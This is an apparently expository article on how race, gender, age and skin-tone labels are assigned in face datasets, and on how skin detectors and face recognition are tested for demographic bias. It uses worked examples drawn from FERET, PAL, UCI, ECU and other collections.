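The racial mix in PAL also varies with age, with white people making up 58% of those under 30 and 91% of those aged 70 or over. If software did worse on white faces than on others, the reason could be that the white people are older on average. A fair comparison has to hold age constant, but that leaves few faces to compare. Recruitment probably complicates comparisons too. Students and pensioners mostly came from different sites, and the team used each site's natural light along with the camera's flash, so some apparent differences between age groups may come from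 the lighting.

### Totals that disagree

The published description of PAL has several small contradictions. The summary lists 575 people, 218 of them under 30, while the full count is 576, with 219 under 30. The number of people aged 70 or over is 148 in one sentence but 158 in the table. The larger figure is almost certainly right, because the same sentence gives a total of 281 people over 50, and the counts in the table add up to 281 only with 158.

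The main table lists 38 young men in the "other" category, but the breakdown by expression lists 40 smiling pictures and 41 profiles for the same group. Each person should have at most one of each. Perhaps some men posed twice, or someone entered their race differently in the two tables.

An error of three people hardly matters in a total of 576, but the "other" category has only three people over 29. Researchers who need exact numbers can recount them from the picture file names, which include each person's race, gender and age.

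## Assigning race, gender, age and skin-tone labels

The PAL team recorded each volunteer's age, sex and race on the day they were photographed, while someone at NIST guessed the same details for FERET's volunteers years later from their pictures. The race labels in the two collections therefore measure different things. Dataset builders can ask the people pictured, have annotators judge the pictures, copy an official record, or use a model to predict the labels. Labels from two of these sources can differ for the same person without either being wrong.

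### Four sources of labels

| Source | What the label measures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | How people describe themselves, or a fact they know, such as their age | It is expensive, and impossible for most pictures from the web |
| Annotators | How a person looks to strangers in a particular picture | Answers vary with the annotator and the lighting |
| Official record | What somebody entered on a form for an administrative purpose | The form's categories and incentives may not suit the test |
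| Model prediction | A guess at one of the above, learned from earlier labels | Errors pile up in the groups the model handles badly |

Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, argue that the choice between self-reported and annotator-assigned labels depends on the question. Self-reported labels are suited to testing whether software fails people who identify as women, while annotators' labels are suited to testing whether it fails people who look dark-skinned in photographs.

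Age is the easiest attribute to record accurately, because a birth date and the date of the photograph are enough to calculate it. An annotator can only judge apparent age, and would label a youthful-looking 55-year-old as being in their forties. A test of accuracy for people over 50 would then leave out some of them.

Labels in official records can be self-reported or assigned by someone else, and dataset builders who copy them have to find out which. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) used a NIST collection of mugshots in which a third party had assigned each person's race. In Brazil, candidates for office declare their own race.

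Labelling faces with a model takes little work, but it can badly distort a count. Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Without Labels*, tested an off-the-shelf gender classifier on 2,504 photographs, mostly of East Asian people, half of them men and half women. It was right for 97.94% of the men and 48.61% of the women, so its labels would put the share of women at about 25% instead of 50%. Further training on other photographs, including some from the same source as the test set, raised its accuracy for women to 96%. A model's labels are therefore reliable only for people like those on whom its accuracy has been checked. The software also has to find a face before it can label it, so the count omits anyone whose face it misses.

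### Why race categories do not transfer between countries

Two datasets can use the same race categories and still sort people differently. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) trained a classifier on each of four datasets that use the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. Each classifier learned to reproduce its dataset's labelling, and all four then labelled the same faces. The classifiers agreed strongly about some people and disagreed about others. Among people an annotator had labelled White, they were most likely to agree about those with blond hair.

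The categories leave much to the labeller's judgement. A person from north-east India may be South Asian by geography and East Asian by appearance, and an Indigenous American fits none of the four. Reducing errors for "Asian" faces in one dataset may therefore not reduce them in another.

Categories also differ between countries. Brazil's 2022 census divides the population into *parda* (45.3%), white (43.5%), black (10.2%), indigenous (0.6%) and yellow (0.4%), the census term for people of East Asian origin. Translators often render *parda* as "mixed-race", but *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Portuguese word because the category depends on appearance and social perception, not ancestry, so people with the same ancestry can legitimately declare different categories. American datasets have no equivalent. A labeller who counted every *parda* person as Black would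 make Brazil 55.5% Black, and one who counted them all as White would make it 88.8% White.

Diano and colleagues built UFPR-PEs, a face recognition benchmark, from public videos of elected Brazilian politicians, who had declared their race or colour when they registered with the electoral court. The gallery has 70,861 official portraits, one per person. The team also collected 10,811 videos of 5,103 of these people, cut each video to 30 seconds and extracted 547,519 images to use as probes. Software picked out the politician's face in each frame by comparing it with the portrait, and annotators then checked every frame. The team kept blurred and partly hidden faces, which other benchmarks often leave out.

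The researchers tested one widely used type of recognition network. They also sorted the images by difficulty, using the similarity score between each image and the same person's portrait.

| Difficulty | Similarity to own portrait | Images | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.60 or more | 240,085 | 99.97% |
| Medium | Between 0.30 and 0.60 | 280,008 | 98.97% |
| Hard | 0.30 or less | 27,426 | 19.10% |
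| All | | 547,519 | 95.41% |

Accuracy was close to perfect for every group in the easy and medium sets. In the hard set, it was highest for white politicians, lower for the black and *parda* groups, which were nearly equal, and lowest for the yellow and indigenous groups.

The sorting is partly circular, because images count as hard when a recognition network has already failed to match them well. Low accuracy on the hard set was therefore almost guaranteed, whatever made the images difficult. Each group's error rate over all its images would be a better guide, since it would also reflect how many of them are hard.

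The results for the smallest groups also look unstable. When Diano and colleagues ran searches in which the person might not be in the gallery, the indigenous group ranked first instead of near the bottom. The indigenous and yellow categories together make up only 1% of Brazilians, so these figures probably come from few politicians.

Diano and colleagues warn that self-declaration also has a weakness here, because Brazil's electoral quotas and public funding rules take race into account and may influence what politicians declare.

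### Fitzpatrick types and the Monk scale

Race labels don't reliably predict how much light a face reflects, because people in one race category differ widely in skin tone and people in different categories can have the same tone. Face shape also varies between groups, independently of skin tone, so a dataset builder who wants to know which of the two affects accuracy needs to record tone separately from race.

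The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick published the best-known skin-type scale in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for white patients with skin disorders. It had four types, and a 1988 revision added two for darker skin. Type I skin always burns and never tans, while type VI never burns and is deeply pigmented. Patients report how their skin reacts to the sun, or a doctor assesses them in person. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of gender classifiers, brought the scale into face research by having people judge skin type from photographs. Howard and colleagues object that these judgements are not really Fitzpatrick types, because a photograph cannot show how skin reacts to the sun.

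They also tested the scale as its inventor intended, with people choosing their own type. At a US government test site in Maryland, 181 Black and 164 white volunteers did this, and the researchers measured the lightness of their cheeks with a colormeter, a handheld device that supplies its own light. Fitzpatrick type explained 48% of the variation in lightness, while race alone explained 72%. Race would probably explain less in a sample with more than two groups, but the scale's poor result is a good reason not to use it for skin colour.

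Google released the Monk scale in 2022. Its designer, the sociologist Ellis Monk, chose ten colours to cover a wider range of people than the Fitzpatrick scale, and annotators pick the closest match. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) asked 1,747 people to rate their own skin and compared the ratings with colormeter readings. On a lightness scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), their skin ranged from about 30 to 70. One Fitzpatrick step corresponded to 14.7 units of lightness and one Monk step to 7.4, so the Monk scale picks up smaller differences. Its lighter colours poorly matched the measured skin of the people who chose them.

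In a second experiment, 1,523 people rated photographs of four Black and four white people. They placed Black faces about two Monk steps darker than white faces of the same measured lightness, and this held for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white raters. All the white faces were rated lighter than about 5 on the scale, and all the Black faces darker. A dataset builder who split the scale there into "light" and "dark" would have sorted these eight people by race, although some of them had equally light skin. With so few faces, the two-step gap is only a rough estimate, but it fits an earlier finding by Levin and Banaji that a face's perceived race changes how light it looks.

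### Calculating skin tone from pixels

A builder can avoid human judgement by calculating skin tone from the image. The usual measure is the individual typology angle (ITA), which uses a standard colour system called CIELAB. In that system L* is lightness, a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. The formula gives an angle in degrees, and a larger angle means lighter skin:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*) × 180/π

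*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* lists the usual skin-tone categories by individual typology angle: very light (55° or more), light (41° to 55°), intermediate (28° to 41°), tan (10° to 28°), brown (−30° to 10°) and dark (below −30°). The study used a spectrophotometer to measure skin directly. In a photograph, lightness (L*) also depends on the light and the camera.

Suppose a face in a photograph has a lightness of 60 and a yellowness of 18. Then (60 − 50) ÷ 18 = 0.556, which gives an ITA of 29.1°, in the intermediate category. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) used images in which software had changed the lighting on a face, and found that lightness changed by up to 6 points. The table applies that change to this example, keeping yellowness fixed for simplicity.

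| Lighting | Lightness (L*) | Yellowness (b*) | ITA | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmer | 54 | 18 | 12.5° | Tan |
| Original | 60 | 18 | 29.1° | Intermediate |
| Brighter | 66 | 18 | 41.6° | Light |

Real photographs can vary far more. Howard and colleagues compared pictures of the same people taken in the same controlled office lighting, but with different cameras and on different days. Each person's measured skin lightness spanned about 38 points on average, three times the difference between the averages for Black and white volunteers. A range that wide, centred on the invented face's lightness, would run from brown to very light.

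Careful photography solves much of the problem. When the team used one camera and corrected each picture against a plain grey background, the correlation between lightness in the picture and the colormeter reading rose from 0.45 to 0.92. Few web photographs allow this correction. Even medical images can mislead. *CAMEO* (2026), a system for diagnosing skin conditions, abandoned ITA because many pictures that ITA classed as "dark" were dark because of shadows, hair or the pigment of the lesion itself.

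Inaccurate skin-tone labels can also make race look like the cause of differences in recognition scores. Howard and colleagues simulated scores that depended on lightness, age and gender but not on race. They then used a statistical procedure to select the variables that explained the scores, and repeated this 1,000 times. With colormeter readings, the procedure selected lightness 97.2% of the time and race 16.5%. With lightness taken from the varied photographs, it selected lightness only 29.2% of the time and race 99.6%, because race served as a proxy for the skin tone that the photographs didn't capture accurately.

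ITA also leaves out redness. Thong and colleagues therefore replaced it with two measures, lightness and a hue angle, arctan(b* ÷ a*), which runs from red at 0° to yellow at 90°. In a set of studio portraits, white and Latino people had similar lightness to Asian people, but most of the Asian faces were on the yellow side of the hue scale. A dataset builder who tracked only lightness could cover the whole range with only Black and white volunteers.

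"Beyond Skin Tone" split lightness at 60 and hue at 55° to group the faces in two popular collections of web photographs. Light, reddish skin made up 47% of CelebAMask-HQ and 53% of FFHQ, while dark, yellowish skin made up only 6% and 5%. Hue can also affect software. When an image generator was used to make skin redder, the accuracy of Microsoft's smile detector on unsmiling faces fell from 81% to 70%. The generator sometimes changed other details too, so hue may not account for the whole drop.

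Hue stayed stable when the software changed the direction and strength of the light, though coloured light would still alter it. Human ratings are a poor substitute for measuring hue. Cook and colleagues found that the largest difference in hue among their volunteers corresponded to little more than one step on the Monk scale.

Dataset builders can also record skin tone as continuous values instead of categories, as *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) does with individual typology angle (ITA) and hue. A small change in lighting then causes a small error in the value rather than moving the person into another category.

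### How much annotators disagree

In *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*, Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021) had three people assign Fitzpatrick types to mugshots of African-American men. All three agreed on 36% of the 982 images in one sample and 31% of the 967 in another. Showing them example faces for each type did not improve agreement, and correcting the colours of the photographs improved it only slightly. After the correction, any two raters were within one type of each other on at least 89% of the images.

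Results on the Monk scale look similar. For *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,564 people and had two more annotators check 1,000 of them. The annotators chose exactly the same tone 38.8% of the time and came within one step 88% of the time. That 88% is a better result than 89% on the Fitzpatrick scale, because two people choosing at random would land within one step 28% of the time on the ten-point Monk scale and 44% of the time on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale.

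Matias and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, of 0.935 out of a possible 1. Alpha can be this high despite the 38.8% figure because a one-step disagreement may lower it only slightly when the people differ widely in tone, and the researchers had picked 100 people from each of the ten tones. The same disagreements in a dataset of mostly medium-toned people would produce a lower alpha.

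A single annotator gave each person one skin-tone label for all of their pictures. Using one label per person is sensible because strong light can make someone with tone 10 look like tone 3. But relying on one annotator means that any habit in how they judged skin tone affects the whole dataset.

Schumann and colleagues photographed 19 people in varied lighting and had five annotators from each of Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines rate the skin tone in each image. Ratings also differed systematically between countries. In a smaller test with professional photographers, those in India tended to rate one person's skin tone 3 to 5, while those in the United States tended to rate it 5 to 7.

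The median of all 25 ratings was still within one step of Monk's own label for 18 of the 19 people. This shows that annotators can learn to use the scale as its designer does, but not that their labels match measured skin colour. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings per image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three. Five ratings may be enough for well-lit pictures.

Annotators can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) had 165 people rate skin tone and found more agreement on pictures of whole faces than on close-ups of skin. A whole face gives annotators more information, but it also lets them guess the person's race, so they may agree partly because they share the bias that Cook and colleagues measured.

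Few researchers report enough about their skin-tone labels for readers to judge them. Of 50 computer vision papers that Barrett and colleagues reviewed, only nine described the labelling process in detail, analysed its uncertainty and reported the resulting mix of skin tones. Four used racial terms as skin tones, including one with a category called "Asian-skin".

### The dispute over labelling identity

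Some critics object to race and gender labels however carefully dataset builders collect them. According to Khan and Fu, Benthall and Haynes argue that racial categories have long stigmatised people, and that using them to measure fairness risks making them seem natural. Broad categories can also hide errors that mainly affect one ethnic group within them.

Critics object to gender labels because most datasets allow only two, and because an annotator or a program assigns them from a face. *Facing Identity* (2024) describes research by Scheuerman and colleagues in which software gave people a gender that did not match their own, which could cause distress. It also discusses Giggle, an app that used face software to decide whether would-be users were women before letting them in.

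The argument for labelling is that nobody can measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to them. The gender classifier that Dong and colleagues tested was right 73% of the time overall but wrong about more than half of the women, which its developers could not have seen without gender labels. Hanna and colleagues, whom Khan and Fu also cite, add that race affects how people are treated, whatever its scientific standing, so ignoring it does not remove the harm.

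This reply makes a convincing case for keeping labels in a test set, but it does not justify software that decides a stranger's gender or a form with only two gender options. Thong and colleagues take roughly this position. They tested commercial gender classifiers for bias but said they did not condone gender classification. Labelling skin tone instead does not avoid the dispute, because skin tone has its own social meaning and annotators' ratings of it depend partly on race.

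Dataset builders can meet some of the objections by letting people describe themselves in their own words or choose several categories, and by storing annotators' impressions separately. Some groups are still too small for a useful error rate. Cook and colleagues dropped 102 volunteers from their first study because too few people had chosen "Other" as their race or a gender other than male or female, and Barrett and colleagues had one non-binary annotator among 165. If builders keep the original answers, later researchers can combine them with those from other collections.

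## Sampling skin colour from face photographs

Dataset builders can lose good labels when they turn one dataset into another. FERET and PAL include labels for race, sex and age. The UCI Skin Segmentation dataset contains hundreds of thousands of colours taken from these two collections, each labelled only "skin" or "not skin".

Engineers train skin segmentation software on tables like this one. According to Lumini and Nanni's *Fair comparison of skin detection approaches on publicly available datasets* (2018), the software's uses include tracking faces and hands, reading gestures and palm prints, filtering out pornography and analysing medical images. If the software misses someone's skin, the program that runs next may not receive their face.

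### What the UCI file contains

Rajen Bhatt and Abhinav Dhall donated the dataset to the public repository of the University of California, Irvine, in July 2012. Each of its 245,057 rows describes one pixel, with three numbers from 0 to 255 for the amounts of blue, green and red, followed by the label. The label marks 50,859 rows as skin and 194,198 as non-skin.

Bhatt and Dhall (2012) say they sampled the colours in *Skin Segmentation* at random from face images of young, middle-aged and old people, of white, black and Asian people, and of both genders. Those categories make 18 combined groups, such as old Asian women. The dataset's description does not give the number of people or pixels in any group, and the file has no column for the person, the group or the image. Nobody can therefore check the claim from the file, even by looking at the colours, because a dark brown pixel could come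 from a Black woman's forehead or from the shadow under a white man's chin.

PAL could have supplied very few older Asian faces. Only three people in its mixed "other" category are over 29, and possibly none of them is Asian. FERET has many more Asian people and may have supplied the rest, but Bhatt and Dhall do not say which pictures they used.

Using two sources also mixes two kinds of photography. FERET's pictures are scans of 35mm film, while the PAL team used a digital camera with a flash. If most of the old faces came from PAL and most of the Asian faces from FERET, some of the colour differences between the groups would be due to the cameras.

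The description is also vague about where the non-skin rows came from. If they came from the same portraits, they mostly show hair, clothes and plain backdrops. Software trained on them would have had few examples of wooden furniture or sand, which are much easier to mistake for skin.

An advantage of leaving out the photographs is that the UCI table shows nobody's face and anyone may download and reuse it, whereas NIST decides case by case who may have FERET. The table's makers could have added a random code for each person, with columns for race, sex and age band, and still kept most of the privacy protection.

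### Many pixels from few people

The UCI dataset has 245,057 rows, a figure that the manual for a later software package wrongly gives as the number of facial images the pixels came from. The colour release of FERET has 11,338 images and PAL has 1,142, so together they could supply at most 12,480 images, about a twentieth of that number, from an even smaller number of people.

Pixels from one face are not independent samples of human skin. They share the same person's pigment and usually the same light and camera, so the hundredth pixel from a cheek adds little to the first 99. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent pixels a clustered sample is worth:

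Effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of pixels, m is the number from each person, and ρ is the share of the variation in colour that lies between people instead of within a single face. Suppose the 50,859 skin pixels came from 500 people, about 102 each, and ρ is 0.5. The real number of people and the real ρ are unknown, so both values are invented. For estimating average skin colour, the sample would then be as informative as about 990 independent pixels. Taking a million pixels from the same 500 people would raise this number only to about 1,000, whereas doubling the number of people would double it.

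An experiment at the computer company Compaq suggests how much a lack of faces matters. In *Statistical Color Models with Application to Skin Detection*, Jones and Rehg trained one skin classifier on thousands of web photographs and another on about 1% of them. The small sample still had 406,135 skin pixels, eight times as many as the UCI file, but they came from only 30 photographs. The area under the ROC curve, an accuracy measure on which a perfect detector scores 1, was 0.942 for the first classifier and 0.890 for the second. The small sample also had fewer pictures without skin, so the lack of faces may not explain the whole difference.

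Clustering also inflates test results. A student using the UCI file will usually set aside a random fifth of the rows for testing. Nearly every face that contributed many pixels will then be in both the training and test sets, so the test will measure how well the software handles people whose pixels were used to train it. Putting all of a person's data in one set avoids this. Matias and colleagues knew who was in each picture, so they could compare the two kinds of split for their skin-tone classifiers. The UCI file can't be split by person because it doesn't record which person each pixel came from.

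### How a histogram classifier works

Jones and Rehg's four-step method is one of the simplest ways to turn labelled pixels into a skin detector, and it shows directly how a sample's composition affects the result.

1. Divide all possible colours into bins. With 256 levels each of red, green and blue there are 16.7 million bins. Jones and Rehg got their best results by merging neighbouring levels to leave 32 of each, which makes 32,768 bins.
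2. Count how many skin pixels fall into each bin, and divide by the total number of skin pixels. The result is the share of skin that has that colour.
3. Do the same with the non-skin pixels.
4. For each pixel in a new picture, look up the two shares for its colour and divide the skin share by the non-skin share. If this likelihood ratio reaches a threshold, label the pixel as skin.

The threshold depends on how common skin is and on how much each mistake matters:

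Threshold = (cost of a false alarm × share of pixels that are not skin) ÷ (cost of a miss × share that are skin)

Skin made up about 10% of the pixels in Jones and Rehg's photographs. If missing a skin pixel is as bad as labelling a non-skin pixel as skin, the likelihood-ratio threshold should be 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. A threshold of 1 is appropriate if missing a skin pixel is considered nine times as bad as a false alarm. The UCI file is about 21% skin, so software that assumes this proportion is normal will label too many pixels as skin in ordinary pictures.

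The method works surprisingly well given that it classifies each pixel separately. At one setting, it found about 80% of skin pixels and wrongly marked 8.5% of non-skin pixels as skin. But in a picture that is 10% skin, only about half of the marked pixels would be skin, because non-skin pixels are so much more numerous. Wood and copper-coloured metal caused dense patches of false alarms, and the detector tended to miss skin in shadow. Jones and Rehg did not report accuracy by skin tone.

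### How the mix of skin tones changes the answer

In this invented example, one dark colour accounts for 2% of the pixels from darker skin, 0.05% of the pixels from lighter skin and 0.5% of non-skin pixels. The classifier's threshold is 1. The table shows how the classifier labels that colour when darker skin makes up 10% or 50% of the skin sample.

| Darker skin's share of the sample | Colour's share of all skin pixels | Likelihood ratio | Label |
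|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.05% = 0.245% | 0.245 ÷ 0.5 = 0.49 | Not skin |
| 50% | 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 0.05% = 1.025% | 1.025 ÷ 0.5 = 2.05 | Skin |

In both rows, the colour is four times as common in darker skin as in the background. With the 10% sample, the classifier still rejects it, because the many lighter-skin pixels lower its overall frequency in the skin sample. The classifier accepts the colour as skin once darker skin makes up about 23% of the sample. Black people made up 11% of FERET in its most detailed count and 15% of PAL. Race is only a rough guide to skin tone, but a sample taken in proportion to those datasets could easily contain less than 23% darker skin.

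Including more darker skin in the sample need not make the classifier reject lighter skin. A light colour with the same figures reversed (2% of lighter skin, 0.05% of darker skin and 0.5% of the background) would have a ratio of 3.61 in the 10% sample and 2.05 in the 50% sample, so the classifier would accept it with either sample.

Accepting the dark colour also causes more false alarms. In a picture of 10,000 pixels, 1,000 of them darker skin, it finds 20 more skin pixels but wrongly marks 45 background pixels. This is worthwhile only if a miss matters more than 2.25 times as much as a false alarm. If the two mattered equally, the threshold would be 9. The colour's ratio could not exceed 4, even if every skin pixel in the sample came from darker skin, so the classifier would reject it.

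A better sample cannot distinguish skin from the background when both are often the same colour, and this problem probably affects dark skin more than most. Jones and Rehg found that black and white were by far the most frequent colours in web photographs. The darker someone's skin, or the dimmer the light on it, the closer its colour is to black and the more background pixels resemble it.

### Other skin collections

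The Compaq set comes from a random sample of a large web crawl, which Jones and Rehg intended to be "representative of the web as a whole". They were trying to match the pictures on the web, so the set includes whatever imbalance the web had then. They sorted the photographs into 4,675 with skin and 8,965 without. To mark the skin, a labeller clicked on a patch and adjusted a slider until the selection had spread over neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Jones and Rehg discarded every unmarked pixel in pictures that contained skin, in case some of it was skin too. This sensible precaution may have left out the hardest cases, such as a forehead partly covered by hair.

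Casati (2013) created SFA ("Skin of FERET and AR") in *A method for human skin segmentation in facial images*. SFA has 876 pictures from FERET and 242 from AR, a 1998 collection of faces on white backgrounds. Each picture has a copy with everything except the skin painted black. SFA also provides patches up to 35 pixels square from every picture, three of skin and five of non-skin. Casati wanted to reduce false alarms by using texture as well as colour, and patches preserve texture that single pixels lose.

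SFA and the UCI file both draw on FERET, but each SFA patch carries the number of its picture. An SFA user can therefore look at the face a patch came from and keep all of a picture's patches together when splitting the data, although pictures in different splits may still show the same person.

The ECU set has 4,000 colour pictures with all exposed skin marked, including arms and hands. Its documentation, Phung, in *Face and Skin Detection Database*, gives a rough count by skin type:

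- 1,665 pictures with whitish or pinkish skin
- 1,402 with yellowish or light brownish skin
- 965 with reddish, darkish or dark brownish skin
- 102 with other types

These add up to 4,134, perhaps because some pictures show people of different types. Lighter skin predominates, but the number of pictures showing very dark skin is unclear because the third category also includes reddish skin.

| Collection | Source | Size | Link from a pixel to its picture |
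|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | FERET and PAL | 50,859 skin pixels and 194,198 others | None |
| Compaq | Web crawl | 13,640 pictures, with 80.4 million skin pixels | A skin mask stored with each picture |
| SFA | FERET and AR | 1,118 pictures | A picture number on each patch |
| ECU | Varied indoor and outdoor pictures | 4,000 pictures | A skin mask for each picture |

Newer collections can have the same gap in their documentation. *Skin* (Li, 2026) labels skin on six parts of the body, including faces, hands and feet, in pictures from public sources. Its description lists skin-tone diversity as a consideration but gives no counts.

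### Measured differences by skin tone

A small test on SFA suggests that darker faces are harder to segment. In *Euclidean Distance Versus Manhattan Distance for New Representative SFA Skin Samples*, Soltani and Benabdelkader (2021) labelled a pixel as skin if its colour was closer to a skin patch than to a non-skin patch. They tested this on 15 pictures and described the skin in each as white, yellow, black or brown. They concluded that accuracy above 90% was possible whatever the skin colour.

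The figures for single pictures are less even. With the Euclidean measure, accuracy averages about 95% over the four white faces and 89% over the nine black and brown ones. Four of those nine stayed below 90% with each of SFA's three skin patches. But several pictures may show the same person. Accuracy here also includes the background, so a difficult background could lower the score of a face whose skin the program marked perfectly.

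In *Color Invariant Skin Segmentation*, Xu, Sarkar and Abbott (2022) ran a much larger test on 2,000 ECU pictures, which they had sorted into the six Fitzpatrick types. They compared Jones and Rehg's histogram method with two neural networks, FCN and U-Net, which can use texture and a pixel's surroundings as well as its colour. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of marked pixels that are skin) and recall (the share of skin pixels that the program marks).

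F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Method | I (lightest) | II | III | IV | V | VI (darkest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 64.7 | 75.9 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 46.8 |
| FCN, ordinary training | 89.0 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 83.4 |
| FCN, with altered colours | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 90.1 | 83.0 |
| U-Net, ordinary training | 87.2 | 89.6 | 90.4 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 84.7 |
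| U-Net, with altered colours | 90.9 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 90.6 | 89.4 | 86.1 |

The histogram method did far worse on type VI than on any other type. Its next lowest score was for the lightest skin, so the scores do not decline steadily as skin gets darker. Scores for types II to V were similar, and a test that divided people only into "light" and "dark" would have hidden much of the problem with type VI.

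Xu and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to training sets dominated by lighter skin. The worked example shows how that could happen, but their results do not prove it. They also tested two methods that use colour rules instead of a table of counts, and these scored 46.9 and 56.5 on type VI against at least 66 on every other type. The designers of those rules may have had lighter skin in mind, or the type VI pictures may have been harder. Because ECU is imbalanced, the type VI scores may also rest on few pictures.

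### Teaching a network to ignore colour

Xu and colleagues addressed the problem by making colour an unreliable clue to skin. They made copies of ECU's 1,600 training pictures with the hues rotated, the colours faded or the image darkened, which gave them 30,400 pictures in all. Each copy kept the skin mask of its original. The network had to mark green, grey and nearly black faces as skin, so it couldn't depend on the usual range of skin colours and had to learn more from texture and context.

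Training with altered colours greatly improved skin detection in unusual pictures, such as greyscale versions of the ECU pictures. The ordinary U-Net found almost no skin in these. Its overlap score (the area that both the program and the human labeller marked, divided by the area that either marked) was 0.55 out of 100, and it rose to 69.4 after the new training. FCN's score rose from 47.1 to 77.2.

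The benefit for dark skin in ordinary pictures was much smaller and less consistent. U-Net's F1 score on type VI rose by 1.3 points, but its score on type V fell by 2.6. FCN's score on type VI fell slightly, and its scores varied more between types than before. Switching from the histogram to an ordinary U-Net had already raised the type VI score by 38 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a network that uses information beyond single pixels, even though its training pictures were mostly of lighter skin.

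The researchers also tried the programs on about 10,000 faces from each of four groups in Racial Faces in the Wild, a collection for testing face recognition. The histogram method marked 45% to 48% of the face area as skin for Caucasian, Asian and Indian people, but only 20% for African people. The ordinary U-Net marked 68% for African people and 65% to 70% for the other groups. The colour-trained version marked 79% for African people.

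Nobody had marked the true skin in these pictures, so the percentages do not measure accuracy. A program that marked every pixel as skin would get 100% for every group. The histogram's low figure for African faces is hard to explain except as missed skin, but the rise from 68% to 79% could mean that U-Net found more skin or that it wrongly marked more hair and background.

### Colour rules in recent work

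Fairness researchers still use simple colour rules to find the skin in a photograph before measuring its tone. *TrustSkin* (2025) examines how the choice of skin-tone measure affects fairness tests of facial-expression recognition software. It selects skin pixels with colour thresholds and then averages them. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025) keeps only the pixels within a fixed range of hue, saturation and brightness, which its researchers had tuned to cover many skin tones.

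A rule that selects skin pixels can bias the measurement if it rejects dark ones. Suppose that half the pixels on a woman's face have a lightness of 30 and half have 40, and that the rule rejects anything below 35. Her average lightness will be measured as 40 instead of 35. The rule would leave a lighter face unchanged, so the people whose skin the software handles worst would be recorded as lighter than they are. Researchers can check for this bias by reporting how much of each face the rule keeps.

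A safer method locates skin by its position on the face. *AI-Face* (2024) uses software that finds landmarks on the face, cuts out the eyes and mouth, and groups the remaining pixels into three clusters by colour. It then matches the largest cluster to the nearest of the ten Monk colours. Pixels don't have to look like skin to be included, but lighting can still change the result, and the software has to find the face first.

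Another approach is to keep the program and change its threshold. *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (2025) argues for a separate threshold for each skin type in medical images, because a single threshold marks too little of the image when a program gives lower scores on dark skin. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.4 for darker-skinned people would accept the colour that scored 0.49, without new photographs. But the operator has to know the person's skin type beforehand. A clinic can record it, but a filter for web pictures would have to estimate it from the same pixels it is classifying.

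Overall skin tone may also matter less than contrast. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) tested programs that outline moles and other lesions, and found that accuracy was only weakly related to a person's skin tone and more strongly related to the difference in colour between the lesion and the skin around it. The researchers limit the finding to the range of skin tones in their data, and outlining a mole is a different task from finding skin. Still, the histogram classifier also depends on contrast, since it fails on skin colours common in the background. Recording the background as well as the skin tone in tests could show whether a program does badly on dark skin everywhere or mainly against dark backgrounds.

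## Measuring accuracy separately for each group

A skin detector labels one pixel at a time, so a tester can give each skin type a single score. Face recognition produces false matches and false non-matches, so a tester needs to measure both error rates for each demographic group, at the threshold the system will use.

### The test procedure

1. Fix one threshold for everyone. It can be the owner's own setting or one that gives a chosen false match rate overall.
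2. Within each group, pair photographs of the same person, preferably taken on different days.
3. Within each group, pair photographs of different people who share the same race, sex and age band.
4. Run all the pairs in random order, so that the program cannot work out from the sequence which ones match. Then calculate both error rates for each group.
5. Calculate the uncertainty of each rate.
6. Compare the groups on each error rate separately.

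Comparing groups starts with the threshold because a difference in similarity scores does harm only when it changes a decision. False matches come from the few pairs of strangers with the highest scores, so comparing groups by their average score across all pairs of strangers reveals little about their false matches.

Testers also have to decide what to do when the software finds no usable face in a photograph. Grother and colleagues give any comparison with such a photograph a score of zero. If the software often fails to find faces in one group, that group's false non-match rate goes up but its false match rate goes down, so the software can look safer for that group than it is. Reporting these failures separately avoids this problem.

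The false match and false non-match rates should be measured at the same threshold, and readers of published results need to check that they were. NIST sets each program's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003 for its table of false matches, but 0.00001 for its table of false non-matches. The two tables also use different photographs, so combining a program's figures from both does not show how it performed in any single test.

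### What a pooled rate hides

Suppose a program's false match rate is 1 in 10,000 for group A and 1 in 1,000 for group B. A tester runs it on a million pairs of photos of different people, with 90% of the pairs from group A.

| Group | Pairs of different people | False matches | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | 90 | 1 in 10,000 |
| B | 100,000 | 100 | 10 in 10,000 |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 190 | 1.9 in 10,000 |

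The pooled rate of 1.9 in 10,000 is less than twice group A's rate and does not show the tenfold gap between the groups. Group B accounts for a tenth of the pairs but more than half of the false matches.

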